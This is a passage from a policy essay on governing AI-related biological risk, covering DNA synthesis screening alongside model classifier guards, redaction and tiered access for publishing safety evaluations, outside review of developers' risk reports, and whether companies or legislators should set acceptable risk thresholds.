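Governments can also use safeguards that don't depend on the AI model. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the order matches a known danger, and have staff investigate anything suspicious. This screening protects against attackers who use an open-weight model or no model at all.

Many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily through an industry group founded in 2009. In 2024 the US government issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. British guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

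Screening works best in combination with safeguards on models. If a classifier guard fails to stop one attacker in ten and screening independently fails to stop one in five, only one in 50 gets past both. But this assumes that every supplier screens. An attacker who finds a supplier that doesn't faces only the guard, and the figure returns to one in ten. Extending a rule from most of the market to all of it can therefore reduce risk more than the remaining market share suggests. Screening also relies on knowledge of known dangers, so it is probably weaker against novel threats.

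### Publishing results without spreading the hazard

Outsiders can check a company's verdict on a model only if they can see the evidence. But a detailed account of what the model got right may itself be hazardous, because it would show an attacker which answers to trust. Journal editors faced a similar problem with the influenza papers of 2011, though a developer may have to decide how much to publish for every new model.

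Anthropic marks the redactions in its published risk reports. The February report lists eight ways in which an attacker might get sustained help from a well-guarded model, but the seventh is redacted, so readers cannot judge whether Anthropic's response to it is adequate. SB 53 allows redactions for public safety and trade secrets, among other reasons. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

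A company can also show a trusted reviewer what it leaves out of its public reports. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had access to internal documents and, from earlier work, to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a public report. That review was about the automation of research. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* covered biology, but relied only on public evidence.

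Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Heavy redactions in a section on biological weapons would not by themselves require one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not done so. Extending the requirement to biology would be a simple improvement, since Anthropic has the best reasons to redact information on that subject.

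Companies can share much more detail with governments privately than they can publish. Under the European code, the AI Office receives a fuller account than the public does, and Anthropic passes intelligence about misuse to authorities where it considers this appropriate. Officials may also know things about attackers that a company does not. But the public then has to trust two institutions instead of one, and other scientists cannot point out mistakes that both have made.

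Tiered access is a compromise. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The team first told suppliers and software makers in confidence so they could improve their systems. The published paper describes the problem in general terms, while a non-profit biosecurity organisation holds the sensitive data and releases them to approved applicants. Bloomfield and colleagues' five levels for biological data follow a similar principle.

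Developers could do the same with evaluations. They might publish the scores and methods for everyone, give the graders' comments to approved researchers, and let a few cleared specialists read the full conversations. Independent scientists could then test the company's reasoning. Someone would still have to vet the applicants and pay for the work, and each additional reader would make a leak more likely. Redaction would still be better for the small part of the evidence that could directly help an attacker.

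### Who should decide

Anthropic wants to keep catastrophic risks low, but that goal leaves open how low is low enough and how much useful research is worth giving up for safety. Critics such as John Thickstun object that companies are making these decisions for society without democratic oversight. People who would die in an epidemic and scientists whose work a filter blocks have no vote on a company's threshold. The companies also have a financial interest in these decisions.

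One reply is that the companies stepped in because governments had not. Without the companies' thresholds there would have been no safeguards in 2025, and legislators later built on the same frameworks. Developers also have the models, the test results and many of the specialists, and they can change a filter in days, whereas a law takes months or years. This is a good defence of what the companies did at the time, but a weaker case for leaving the decisions with them, because knowing what a model can do gives nobody special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

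Anthropic largely accepts this. In its policy, the company says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The company also wants countries to harmonise their standards. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the company's leaders, who decide with oversight from a board committee.

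Legislators could set the acceptable level of risk themselves, as regulators have done in other industries. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby. A similar limit for AI would give voters some influence over how much risk is accepted, but no developer could currently show that it had met one. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic, with more capable AI, runs from 0.15% to 13%, which is too wide to show whether the risk is below a limit of, for example, 1%.

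Legislators can still decide who bears the burden of proof. They could require a developer to keep its safeguards on until an independent reviewer agrees that they are unnecessary, which would turn Anthropic's 2025 precaution into a general rule. This would not require a precise estimate of the risk, but it would give the reviewer considerable power over biological research, so scientists would need a way to appeal.
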